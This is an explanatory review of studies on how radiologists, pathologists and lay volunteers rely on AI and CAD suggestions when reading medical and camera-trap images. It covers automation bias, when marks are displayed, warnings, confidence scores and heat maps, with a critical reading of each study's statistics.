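An average over readers can hide opposite effects, just as an average over images can. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a British study of an older CAD system. Fifty professionals (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians) had each read the same 180 mammograms with and without the software, in random order. Sixty of the women had cancer. The original study had found no significant effect of CAD on sensitivity or specificity, and no sign that it affected strong and weak readers differently.

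Povyakalo and colleagues measured the difficulty of each of the 60 cancers by the share of the 50 readers who missed it without CAD. That share was zero for 18 of the cancers. They measured each reader's ability by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for someone who recalls women at random and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes. The readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The researchers then estimated how the effect of CAD varied with difficulty and ability together.

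For the 44 weaker readers, CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, most of which the software had marked. That is about 32 more correct recalls out of 1,980 decisions. For the six strongest readers, it lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest cancers, or about 13 fewer correct recalls out of 90. An average across all readers and cancers could therefore be close to zero despite both effects.

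This is probably because the software itself missed most of the difficult cancers. Weak readers would usually have missed those cancers anyway. Strong readers would have found more of them alone, so taking the absence of a mark as reassurance could make them miss more cancers they would otherwise have found. In two further studies by members of the same team, which included many cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, radiologists were significantly less sensitive with CAD than without it.

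The size of the loss is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points, the estimate rests on six people, and the researchers used the results to decide where to divide strong readers from weak ones and hard cancers from easy ones. Luck could also explain the loss, since anyone who scores exceptionally well in one session probably had some good fortune and will tend to do worse in another, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt this explanation because their ability score did not correlate reliably with the number of cancers a reader found alone, but with a p-value of 0.08, that is only weak evidence against it. They rightly call the analysis exploratory.

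The chest X-ray data don't show the same pattern. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 diagnostic tasks in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, using data from the research programme that Agarwal and colleagues describe. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much a radiologist gained or lost from AI assistance. Agarwal and colleagues report that accuracy without AI did not predict this either.

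In the full experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better on average with AI. That count alone is weak evidence that they really differ, because about half would have improved by chance even if the AI had affected nobody. But the estimated weights on the AI's evidence did vary between radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Martin in which radiologists gained more if they judged their own accuracy well. This makes sense because the formula for the ideal combination requires readers to know both their own accuracy and the model's, and participants in most studies are told only the model's.

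### Working against the clock

Time pressure gives people another reason to rely on a machine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested its effect on 28 pathology specialists, just over half of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. In each round, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. Estimating a percentage is different from deciding whether an image contains any tumour cells, but it still requires telling tumour cells from other cells across the whole image.

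The specialists' final estimates were close to a blend of their own earlier figure, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's, with a weight of 0.44. These weights apply to percentages, so they can't be compared directly with the radiologists' weights of 0.26 and 0.88, which apply to the logarithm of the odds. The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

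Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires in a sample. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 67 had crossed this cut-off to the AI's side. The AI's advice corrected an error in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38. A tool can therefore reduce the average error and still cause more wrong decisions at a cut-off than it corrects.

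The study's figure of 7% for automation bias comes from those 38 cases. It counts them as a share of all 560 estimates, including many where the specialist was wrong to begin with or the AI was right. The overturn rate, which is their share of the correct judgements that met with wrong advice, must be higher. But the advice may not have caused all 38. A specialist who first judges a sample to be 27% tumour may well say 23% two weeks later without any help, and the study had no second unaided round to measure how often that happens.

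There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors were larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points from the true value compared with 19.4. But the errors varied so much that chance could easily produce this difference with only 19 cases in each group, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it for significance. There is better evidence that the specialists relied more on the AI under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (no movement towards the AI's estimate) to 1 (full adoption), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant change. The researchers note that real time pressure usually comes from a backlog of cases rather than a countdown, so people may respond to it differently.

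### Why the findings on expertise disagree

In the pathology experiment, more experienced specialists relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 on the same scale for each step up through four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. Very experienced radiologists also resisted wrong BI-RADS grades and false marks on brain arteries better than less experienced ones. Yet CAD seems to have hurt the best mammogram readers, and experience predicted almost nothing in the chest X-ray data. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, a 2021 review, found a similar split in studies of chest X-rays and CT scans. Some reported that less experienced doctors gained the most from AI, while others reported that more experienced doctors did.

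Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The reliance score in the pathology experiment counts movement towards good and bad advice alike, so a low score can mean sound judgement or mere stubbornness. Nor does being hard to sway guarantee a small loss. On targets that the model misses, the loss of sensitivity is

share found alone × share of those given up because of the model

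Suppose that a trainee finds 30% of such cancers alone but gives up half of them when using the software, while a specialist finds 80% and gives up a quarter. The specialist gives way half as often but loses more accuracy, 20 percentage points compared with the trainee's 15. A study measuring how often people give way would find that expertise protects them, but a study measuring lost accuracy would find the opposite. The specialist would still be the better reader with the software, finding 60% of the cancers compared with the trainee's 15%.

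Who is misled most also depends on the kind of error. Experience helped most in experiments that used false marks or wrong grades, which expertise helps a reader to check. The strongest mammogram readers did worse mainly on cancers that the software had missed, where there was no mark to check.

Studies also define expertise differently. Povyakalo and colleagues measured ability directly from the readers' answers, while the pathology experiment and most reader studies counted years or grouped people by training. Someone can read images for 20 years without becoming especially accurate. Confidence can't simply stand in for expertise either, because pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident with the AI's estimate on the screen relied on it more. The second group may have followed the AI because they felt sure, or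 felt sure because their answer now agreed with the AI's.

Many of the groups are also tiny, as in the aneurysm study, and only two of the 28 pathology specialists had worked for less than five years. According to the 2021 review, inexperienced readers can differ so much from one another that a small study misses a real benefit for them.

How much weight an aid deserves depends on how accurate the reader is. A model with a d′ of 2.0 deserves more weight than the judgement of a reader at 1.5 and less than that of a reader at 2.5, so two people who rely on it to different degrees may both be right. *Exploring Individual Differences in Reliance on AI-Assisted Visual Search* (Bancilhon, Siqi-Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study involving the US Army's research laboratory, describes an online experiment that controls for this. Participants first searched for a letter T among Ls without help. The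 researchers then set the AI's rates of hits, misses and false alarms to match each person's own. With equal accuracy and independent errors, everyone should give the AI the same weight as their own judgement, and the best possible d′ is about 1.4 times what each person achieves alone. Any large differences in reliance would then have to come from the people themselves, so the researchers also surveyed their personality, their trust in automation and their views of AI. The conference abstract describes the design but reports no results.

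## When and in what form the suggestion is shown

No display design for image search has clearly kept the benefit of right suggestions while reducing the harm from wrong ones. Students who searched mammograms before seeing any marks missed fewer cancers when the mark was in the wrong place, but more when it was in the right place. Hiding the model's guess helped people judge camera-trap images, but the researchers had chosen images on which the guess was right no more than half the time.

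### At once, on request or after a first search

Software can show its marks from the start or hold them back until the reader has searched the image alone. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls the software a concurrent reader in the first case and a second reader in the second. Marks are held back because a prediction may sway doctors who have not yet formed a view. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes a system that shows eye doctors its findings only after they submit their own. Some readers impose the delay themselves. In *Co-Annotator* (2026), a trainee eye doctor describes turning off the AI's overlay to see the raw scan, then turning it back on to check that first impression.

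*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports two experiments in which the psychologist Melina Kunar compared these options. In each, 20 students searched 1,000 mammograms under one option and 1,000 under another. Each set of 1,000 included 100 images with a cancer. A red box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these images, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

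In the first experiment, the boxes either appeared with the image or were available on request after the student had answered. When the boxes were available on request, students asked for them on only 34% of images, and not reliably more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared with the image, but their false-alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%.

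Most of that drop in false alarms probably came from students seeing fewer false boxes. When they asked for help and a box appeared on a healthy image, they raised more false alarms than when boxes appeared automatically. This suggests that choosing to see a box did little to protect them from being misled by it. It doesn't show that asking made them more likely to trust the box, because they may have asked mainly about images that already worried them.

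Earlier researchers had found benefits from showing marks when people asked for them. Kunar notes that one of those studies used a set of images with many cancers and another awarded points for good answers, which may have encouraged people to ask for the marks more often.

In the second experiment, students always saw the boxes after answering and could then change their answer. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared from the start, and raised no more false alarms. The improvement came from images with a misplaced box. When an image with a cancer had no box at all, the delay made no reliable difference.

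The delay also led students to miss more cancers when the box was correct. They missed 11% when they searched the image before seeing the box, and only 6% when they saw it immediately. The boxes were the same in both cases, so some students must have rejected a correct one. Kunar suggests that people defended their first answer, or found a box easier to ignore once they had looked at the image without it. Students also spent only about half a second on the second look, compared with 1.25 seconds on the first.

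Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often the software fails. In this study, it failed to mark 40% of the cancers correctly. The published figures imply that the delay reduced misses among those cancers by 14 to 28 percentage points, depending on how the overall averages weight the different kinds of image, and increased misses among the others by 5 points. If these effects stayed the same, showing the boxes at once would lead to fewer missed cancers if the software correctly marked more than about 75% to 85% of them. But people rely more on better software, so the delay might then prevent more misses when the software is wrong.

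The students did not have to locate the cancer, so those who wrongly trusted a misplaced box were also counted as having found it. Kunar thinks this trust explains why the delay helped on images with a misplaced box, because students who had found nothing assumed the software had detected something they had missed. If so, they should also have accepted more boxes on healthy images, which look the same to someone who has not noticed a cancer, but false alarms on healthy images did not rise. It seems more likely that many students had found the cancer during their first search and kept their answer when the box appeared elsewhere.

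Signal detection measures do not establish whether the delay helped students find the cancer. Students became more willing to say "present" with the delay, but their sensitivity (d′) did not improve overall. Kunar calls this puzzling because such a shift should also have produced more false alarms. Having students click on the cancer would show whether they had found it.

There is little evidence on timing from experts. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a systematic review of lung-cancer screening, found eight studies of radiologists or radiographers reading with AI, nearly all of which tested concurrent display. Concurrent display generally raised trained radiologists' sensitivity and lowered their specificity compared with reading alone, but this comparison cannot show how delaying the AI's suggestions would have changed the results.

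### Does a promised second look make the first one careless?

A reader who knows that the software's marks will follow has less reason to search thoroughly before they appear. If readers treat the software as a safety net, they may only glance at the image when they are supposed to search it unaided.

Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested this with 52 non-experts, who searched 100 synthetic images for clusters of microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer. Each person searched the images both without software and with software marks that appeared after a first look. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 48 participants.

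When people expected software to mark the images, they looked at significantly less of each image before the marks appeared than they did without the software. The published test result corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.8, which is large.

But they did not find significantly fewer of the targets the software failed to mark. The standardised difference was about 0.1. With 52 people, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.4 or more, but could have missed a smaller one. People may also have made up for the hasty first search during their second look, or the areas they skipped may rarely have contained a target they could have found.

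Kunar argues that her results count against the safety-net worry, since students missed fewer cancers when the boxes came later. However, both of her conditions included boxes, so she could not tell whether the first search was worse than a search by people who expected no help. After many answers in the first experiment came in less than a fifth of a second, she also urged students in the second to take their time, a reminder that busy readers may not get.

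When a study has readers answer before and after seeing the software's output, a careless first search makes the unaided baseline too low, so the software appears more useful than it is. Du-Crow and colleagues recommend that studies of CAD take this into account.

Even after searching an image carefully on their own, readers may drop a correct finding once they see the software's suggestions. *Artificial intelligence-supported lung cancer detection by multi-institutional readers with multi-vendor chest radiographs* tested physicians before and after they used a commercial product. It includes an example of a physician who found a lung cancer without the software, then withdrew the finding because the software had not marked it.

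### Graded marks and written messages

An ordinary mark looks the same whether a spot barely passes the software's threshold or far exceeds it. A graded mark uses colour or brightness to show how strong the evidence is. False marks then tend to be fainter than correct ones, which gives readers some basis for dismissing them.

In a laboratory test of this idea, 15 people looked for a reddish patch of dots among six patches of ambiguous colour. With yes-or-no marks, a grey ring surrounded 90% of the targets and 10% of the other patches. With graded marks, every patch had a ring, and its colour was stronger when there was more evidence that the patch was a target. Accuracy, measured by AUC, was higher with the graded rings, and people took no longer to answer.

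Two follow-up experiments found the same advantage for graded marks, but it was small. In one, graded marks did better than yes-or-no marks that appeared readily, but their advantage over yes-or-no marks that appeared more sparingly could have been due to chance. People still missed more targets when targets were rare, even with graded marks. In the other experiment, people still benefited when only the patches above the threshold had graded marks, so a display would not need to colour the whole image.

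These experiments did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong marks, so it is unclear whether the graded rings reduced the loss from wrong marks, increased the gain from right ones, or did both. The software's evidence was also independent of the colours people could see. A real model uses the same image as the reader, so its graded marks would probably add less.

Another option is to leave the image unmarked and put a message beside it. This avoids covering tissue or drawing the reader's eyes to one spot. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested this in four experiments with 152 students in total. Each student searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The system flagged 20 of the 30 images with cancer and 90 of the healthy ones. In two experiments the flag read "Cancer Present", and in the other two it read "Cancer Likely". For the remaining images,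 the system either showed no message or labelled them "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

The software still influenced students when the box was removed. Across the experiments, they missed unflagged cancers more often than flagged ones and raised more false alarms on healthy images that the system had flagged. The difference in misses was greater when every image had a message.

For students who knew how the system worked, an explicit "Cancer Absent" gave no more information than a blank space. Either way, 10 of the 190 unflagged images, or about 5%, contained a cancer. But students missed more cancers overall when the system displayed its negative results. Readers may overlook what a blank space implies, or may find it easier to disagree with a blank space than with a statement.

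Participants missed the fewest cancers when the system labelled flagged images "Cancer Present" and showed no message on the rest. False alarms did not differ between the four systems. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing this combination in clinics, but the wording is a problem because only 20 of the 110 images labelled "Cancer Present" contained a cancer. A radiologist who found the message wrong more than four times in five might soon stop taking it literally.

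These experiments also show why the gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers is a poor way to choose a design. The gap was wider with "Cancer Present" than with "Cancer Likely". With "Cancer Likely" and silence, it reversed, and students missed more of the flagged cancers. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this reversal. That system would look the safest by the gap alone, but its users missed more cancers in total than those who saw "Cancer Present" and silence. None of the students worked without messages, so the experiments have no unaided baseline.

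### Boxes, heatmaps and the patient's file

Radiologists may respond differently to the form of a suggestion, because they are trained and have a professional record to protect. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan, first alone and then with a label, "Normal" or "Abnormal", which they believed came from an AI program. A researcher had chosen the labels and made 12 wrong. Six radiologists took part, but the analysis left out one who had doubted the cover story.

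In one session, the radiologists believed the label would stay in the patient's file, and in another they believed the hospital would delete it. In the last session, the label would stay on file, and a box also surrounded the suspicious area whenever the label was "Abnormal".

| | Cancers missed when the label was wrongly "Normal" | False alarms when the label was wrongly "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
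| No label | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label kept on file, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels did considerable harm in every form, and the differences between the forms were small by comparison. Deleting the label reduced false alarms by a statistically significant 5.5 percentage points, or about two of the 40 decisions on those X-rays. The reduction in misses could have been due to chance. As with the false marks on brain scans, fear of legal consequences may make the effect stronger in real work.

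The boxes appeared to prevent some misses, lowering the rate from 33.0% to 20.7%, or by two or three of 20 decisions, even though the four cancers involved had no box. They were labelled "Normal", so their X-rays looked the same in both sessions. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the "Normal" ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing every X-ray for the fourth time, and familiarity could explain such a small improvement.

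The box also made the radiologists better at confirming cancers that the label correctly called "Abnormal". It is the most promising of the three forms because it improved on the plain label both when the software was right and when it missed a cancer. Testing it in a random order, with more than four missed cancers, would show whether the advantage is real.

The form of the AI's output may hardly matter when radiologists find the images easy. In *Observer performance and eye-tracking variations as a function of AI output format*, five experienced radiologists and three residents looked for signs of COVID on chest X-rays. The AI gave a single word, a graph of probabilities, a heatmap (colours over the image that show where the model found evidence) or a heatmap with a graph. Most decisions were correct without AI. With AI, fewer than 1% of decisions changed from right to wrong, and about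 1% from wrong to right. With so few errors to correct and so few changed decisions, the study could not show which format is safest.

### Passing on an image without a guess

A model can also handle the images it scores with confidence and pass the rest to a person. The designer must then decide whether to show that person the model's prediction. Bondi and colleagues tested this choice on camera-trap images from the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal because heat or wind set off the camera.

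The researchers gave 198 online volunteers 80 images that the model would have deferred to a person, and asked whether each contained an animal. They selected the images so that the model's guess was right on exactly half. For each image, a volunteer saw either no message, a message that the model had deferred to a person, the model's guess, or both messages. The table gives the share of correct answers. The figures for the conditions that showed a guess are derived from the published averages.

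| | Guess hidden | Guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No message about deferral | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Message that the model had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they were told that the model had deferred but were not shown its guess. Bondi and colleagues think this message led people to expect a hard image and concentrate more, but they did not record how long people took. Two experts who worked with the Serengeti images also did better when they knew that the model had deferred.

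When volunteers saw only a wrong guess, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, significantly below the 50% expected by chance. Without a guess, people were right on about half of these images, so accuracy fell below half once wrong guesses changed some of their correct answers.

Wrong guesses lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while right ones raised it by only 5.1, mainly because people had more correct answers to lose than wrong answers to fix. On images that the model got right, about 34% of answers were wrong without the guess, and seeing it corrected 15% of those. On images that the model got wrong, about 51% of answers were right without the guess, and seeing it overturned 17% of those. People therefore switched to wrong guesses about as often as to right ones. They switched more often when they were unsure, as one would expect if they could not tell which guesses were right.

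The even split between right and wrong guesses made showing the guess look more harmful than it would have been in use. By the break-even formula, showing it would raise accuracy if the model were right on more than about 63% of the images it passed on to people. In the researchers' full test set, the model was right on 57.7% of those images, so showing its guess would have lowered accuracy by less than one point, assuming people responded in the same way.

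Withholding guesses also does not prevent the model's confident errors. Of about 150,000 test images, the model passed 1,297 on to volunteers. It was 97.8% accurate on the rest, which leaves roughly 3,300 wrong answers, compared with about 550 wrong guesses among the images it passed on. Volunteers never saw the other images, so they could not over-rely on the model for them or correct its errors.

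### What each design costs in time

Passing only the uncertain images to a human reviewer saves the most time. Bondi and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 of the 109,000 images from a typical month would need human review, which would take no more than three hours, compared with 302 hours for all of them. The 302 hours assume ten seconds per image, but the researchers estimate that an easy image takes about one second, so reviewing everything would take closer to 33 hours. Reviewing only the uncertain images would still remove about nine-tenths of the work.

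Having readers search before they see the marks usually takes longer than showing the marks at once. The European guide reports that several studies of lung scans found shorter reading times and only slightly poorer performance when marks were shown from the start, though the evidence is limited and the results vary. Readers may prefer the faster arrangement even when it is less accurate. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), which used sleep recordings instead of images, people counted brief awakenings more accurately when they used AI as a later check, but many wanted it from the start.

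Even concurrent marks can slow people down compared with working alone. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), median reading time rose from 107 to 122 seconds for a junior reader and from 89 to 103 seconds for a senior one. According to the European guide, AI makes reading normal mammograms faster but abnormal ones slightly slower. In the COVID study, readers also tended to take longer with more complex displays, such as a heatmap with a graph, and their eyes moved back and forth more between the X-ray and the output.

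*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* found that showing boxes added an average of 4.9 seconds to the reading of each chest X-ray with a correctly marked lesion. Some of the extra time may have come from unfamiliarity, because the three radiologists always read the X-rays with boxes first, then without them at least two weeks later.

When the boxes were correct, one of those radiologists typically spent about 5 seconds on an X-ray, while the other two spent 13 and 15. On the 12 X-rays that had a lesion but no boxes, the fast reader's accuracy fell from 67% without the software to 17% with it, while the two slower readers did slightly better with it. Three people are too few to show that speed caused the difference, but a display that saves time by discouraging a full search could cause the same kind of loss.

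## Warnings, confidence scores and explanations

A suggestion can come with a warning that it may be wrong, a confidence score, or a picture, such as a heat map, of what the model responded to. Strong warnings have reduced some errors among students, and six radiologists accepted the model's wrong grades about half as often when they also saw heat maps. But in another experiment, volunteers who had read a warning still made eight times as many errors as people working alone on images where the model was wrong.

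### Telling people that the marks can be wrong

Kunar and Watson found that only a strongly worded warning helps, in three experiments that each had 40 participants with no medical training. In the first, participants searched 400 mammograms, half of which contained a mass. A red box surrounded the mass in 60% of those images and ordinary tissue in another 20%, and the rest had no box. Half of the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups did not differ reliably in misses or false alarms. Both groups were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the box was somewhere else.

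The second experiment used blunter instructions, which told one group that the boxes had accurately predicted where cancers were and to use them, and the other that the boxes were often incorrect and to ignore them. When the box was in the wrong place, the warned group missed fewer cancers (a standardised difference of 0.69). It also raised fewer false alarms on healthy images with a box (0.72). The evidence for each of these differences is weak, since the data were only about twice as likely with a real difference as without one. The evidence is much stronger for d′, which combines misses and false alarms and was clearly higher for the warned group when boxes were wrong (1.15).

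People still made some use of the boxes, as they missed the fewest cancers when the box was correct. Had they fully obeyed and ignored the boxes, they would have lost that benefit. Slower searching does not explain how they resisted the wrong boxes, since they averaged 1.6 seconds per image, compared with 1.7 for the group that read the praise.

In the third experiment, where only 10% of images contained a cancer, the strong warning again reduced false alarms on images with a box (0.96) but did not reliably reduce misses. The warning did not help in either experiment when a cancer had no box. Missing these cancers is the error that matters most with software that rarely marks the wrong spot. Kunar and Watson think a warning cannot overcome people's tendency to stop searching early and to need stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. The warning may also have given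 people more reason to doubt a box than to doubt an image without one.

These experiments had no neutral group, so the differences could come from the praise as well as the warning. In the second experiment, 60 of the 105 boxes surrounded a cancer (57%). In the third, only 60 of 305 did (20%), so "often incorrect" was an understatement and the praise was misleading. People who read the praise may have accepted false boxes that they would have rejected without a message. That would still be a useful finding, because Kunar and Watson expect companies to advertise the benefits of their software and say little about its errors.

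### The same warning, tested twice

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in a task that needed no searching. Participants played clinicians and classified pictures of invented tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. A label above each picture, "positive" or "negative", supposedly came from an AI. The label was wrong on 10 of 60 pictures, always those with the same mix of colours. Participants then classified another 25 pictures without labels.

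In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither. These groups made errors on 13%, 20% and 29% of the pictures with a wrong label, respectively. The only reliable difference was between students who read "20% wrong" and those who read no figure, and only in the second half of the aided pictures. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, although the groups that read these two statements did not differ reliably. Earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, also found no difference between the two wordings, though both made people less willing to follow an AI's advice.

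Not knowing the error rate does not explain why the students followed wrong labels. Those who were given no figure made the most errors, yet their estimate afterwards of how often the AI had been wrong, 22%, was the closest of the three groups' estimates to the true 17%. They had a fair idea of how often the AI failed but could not work out from that which labels to reject.

The other two experiments replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and can be biased. Online volunteers who did not get the warning read only that such systems can help reduce human error. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but received no labels. The table shows how often each group misclassified the kind of picture that the AI got wrong. The error rates for the second experiment are averages of its subgroups.

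| | No warning | Warning | Never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, AI on | 30% | 17% | – |
| Second experiment, AI off | 28% | 14% | – |
| Third experiment, AI on | 35% | 32% | 4% |
| Third experiment, AI off | 24% | 15% | 6% |

The warning nearly halved the errors in the second experiment but made no reliable difference in the third while the AI was on. The task and the wording were the same, so chance probably exaggerated the benefit in the second experiment, hid a real one in the third, or both. Compared with the unaided baseline, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points without the warning and 28 points with it.

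Some people kept making the AI's mistakes after it was turned off. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning protected people from this, because only those who had not read it still differed reliably from people who had never had the AI. But people who had read the warning did not differ reliably from those who had not, so this protection is uncertain too.

The AI also lowered overall accuracy from about 97% to 94%, if all 60 pictures count equally. The AI was right 83% of the time, well above the old 70% rule of thumb, but people who make almost no mistakes on their own have little to gain from such an aid, no matter how the instructions describe it.

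Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tried to make some radiologists more favourable towards AI and others more critical of it before the radiologists graded mammograms. This had little effect on how much they followed the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong.

### Numbers beside the marks

Unlike a general warning, a confidence score varies between suggestions, so it could show people which ones deserve a closer look. RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports that Thomas Dratsch, who led the experiment with wrong BI-RADS grades, suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its outputs, and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

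A confidence value is useful only if suggestions with high values are correct more often than those with low values. Ideally it is also calibrated, meaning that about 80% of marks with a value of 80 are correct. In one experiment, people readily used confidence values even though the values failed this test.

Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, had non-experts search synthetic images for clusters of microcalcifications, which were present in 40% of the images. Participants had to click on a suspicious spot to find out whether the software had marked it. If it had, a circle appeared with a confidence score from 1 to 100, coloured from yellow for low confidence to red for high. The software had marked 90% of the clusters and, on average, two other spots per image.

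People accepted 87% of the correct marks they called up and 68% of the false ones. They were more likely to accept marks with higher numbers, whether correct or false, but the effect was stronger for correct marks. When they clicked on a spot and no mark appeared, they reported a cluster there no more than about 4% of the time. They had presumably only half suspected many of these spots, so the missing mark may not have changed all of those decisions.

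The numbers, however, did not help to distinguish correct marks from false ones. The number on a correct mark reflected the share of earlier volunteers who had found that cluster without help, and the researchers drew the numbers for false marks at random from the same distribution. Of the 236 marks available in a set of 100 images, 36 (15%) were on a cluster, and a mark with a 90 was no more likely to be one of them than a mark with a 30. Since chance alone decided which false marks got high numbers, the numbers themselves must have made people more willing to accept those marks. The effect was stronger for correct marks because a high number on those meant that the cluster was easy to see.

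The marks did not improve the search, which is unsurprising given such numbers. People found 67.3% of the clusters without the software and 65.7% with it, and placed 0.26 false marks per image without it and 0.22 with it. Neither difference was reliable. Du-Crow and colleagues contrast this result with studies of radiologists using interactive marks. In one of those studies, AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.86. Real software gives higher values to more suspicious tissue, so its numbers carry at least some information.

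A second experiment added a score from 1 to 10 for the image as a whole. The score was informative, since 82% of the images with a 10 contained a cluster, compared with 14% of those with a 7 or less. People searched longer and raised more false alarms when the score was high, and did less of both when it was low. But they did not find reliably more clusters, even in the images with a 10. Too few low-scoring images contained a cluster to show whether searching them faster caused misses, which is the main danger of telling someone that an image is probably clear.

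Confidence scores can also mislead people with medical training. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that high scores increased healthcare professionals' trust in an AI for breast cancer but led them to over-rely on it, which lowered their accuracy. When scores were low, they trusted it less and took longer to decide.

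### Telling readers when to rely on themselves

A system presented at the RSNA meeting in late 2026 uses its model's uncertainty to give advice in words instead of a percentage. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) reports that the system sorts mammograms into three zones: those where a positive prediction is reliable, those where a negative prediction is reliable, and those where it suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment.

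Average sensitivity was 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The comparison with unassisted reading implies that the figures describe people's readings, not the model alone. But Hall does not give the number of readers or cases, and one of the researchers, Manisha Bahl, says that larger reader studies are needed.

The gain is hard to interpret because specificity, positive predictive value and AUC did not differ reliably between the three conditions. If the system helped readers find a third more of all the cancers without recalling more healthy women, AUC should normally rise too. The study may have been too small to detect that rise. Alternatively, readers may mainly have become more willing to recall women, and the study may have been too small to detect the resulting fall in specificity.

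The set of mammograms must also have had a much higher share of cancers than screening does, because about a third of the women whom unaided readers cleared had cancer. The negative predictive value was only 66.4% without AI, compared with 94.6% with the new system.

Hall gives no separate results for cases where the AI was wrong, so the study does not yet show that the system reduces over-reliance. The uncertain zone resembles the message that a model had deferred to a person, which helped volunteers with camera-trap images. The zone for reliable negatives could instead increase over-reliance, because when the model confidently misses a cancer, the radiologist will read that its all-clear can be trusted. The size of this risk depends on how often the model makes such errors.

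### Heat maps of what the model responded to

A saliency map shows which pixels most influenced the model's output, so it could let a reader catch an error that they would miss from the grade alone. If the model grades a mammogram as suspicious but the map is brightest over a skin fold or the edge of the picture, the reader has a reason to dismiss the grade.

Grad-CAM, a common method, works from the inside of the neural network. The later layers of an image network contain many small grids, each of which records where the network has detected some pattern. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a given answer would change if the values in each grid rose slightly, and averages this over the grid to get a weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and discards the negative values:

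map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

where A₁ to Aₙ are the grids and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. The grids are much coarser than the original image, so the result is a soft blob of colour over a region and not an outline. It shows where the evidence for the answer was, but not what the model took that evidence to be.

Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan led the most encouraging test of such maps with radiologists, published in *European Radiology* in 2026. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with an AI's suggested grades, and finally with the grades and Grad-CAM heat maps. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the grades up or down by one category. In some of these cases, the radiologists saw the grade before deciding, and in others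 they saw it afterwards and could change their minds.

| Decisions misled by an altered grade | Grade alone | Grade and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Grade shown first, all six radiologists | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Grade shown first, the two least experienced | 41.7% | 20.0% |
| Grade shown after a first decision, all six | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

With the heat maps, radiologists at every level of experience were misled by altered AI grades much less often. The least experienced improved the most, while the most experienced were still misled in about one altered case in six. When the AI's grades were unaltered, radiologists were 90.1% accurate with the maps, compared with 86.2% unaided, so they had not simply begun to reject all of the AI's grades.

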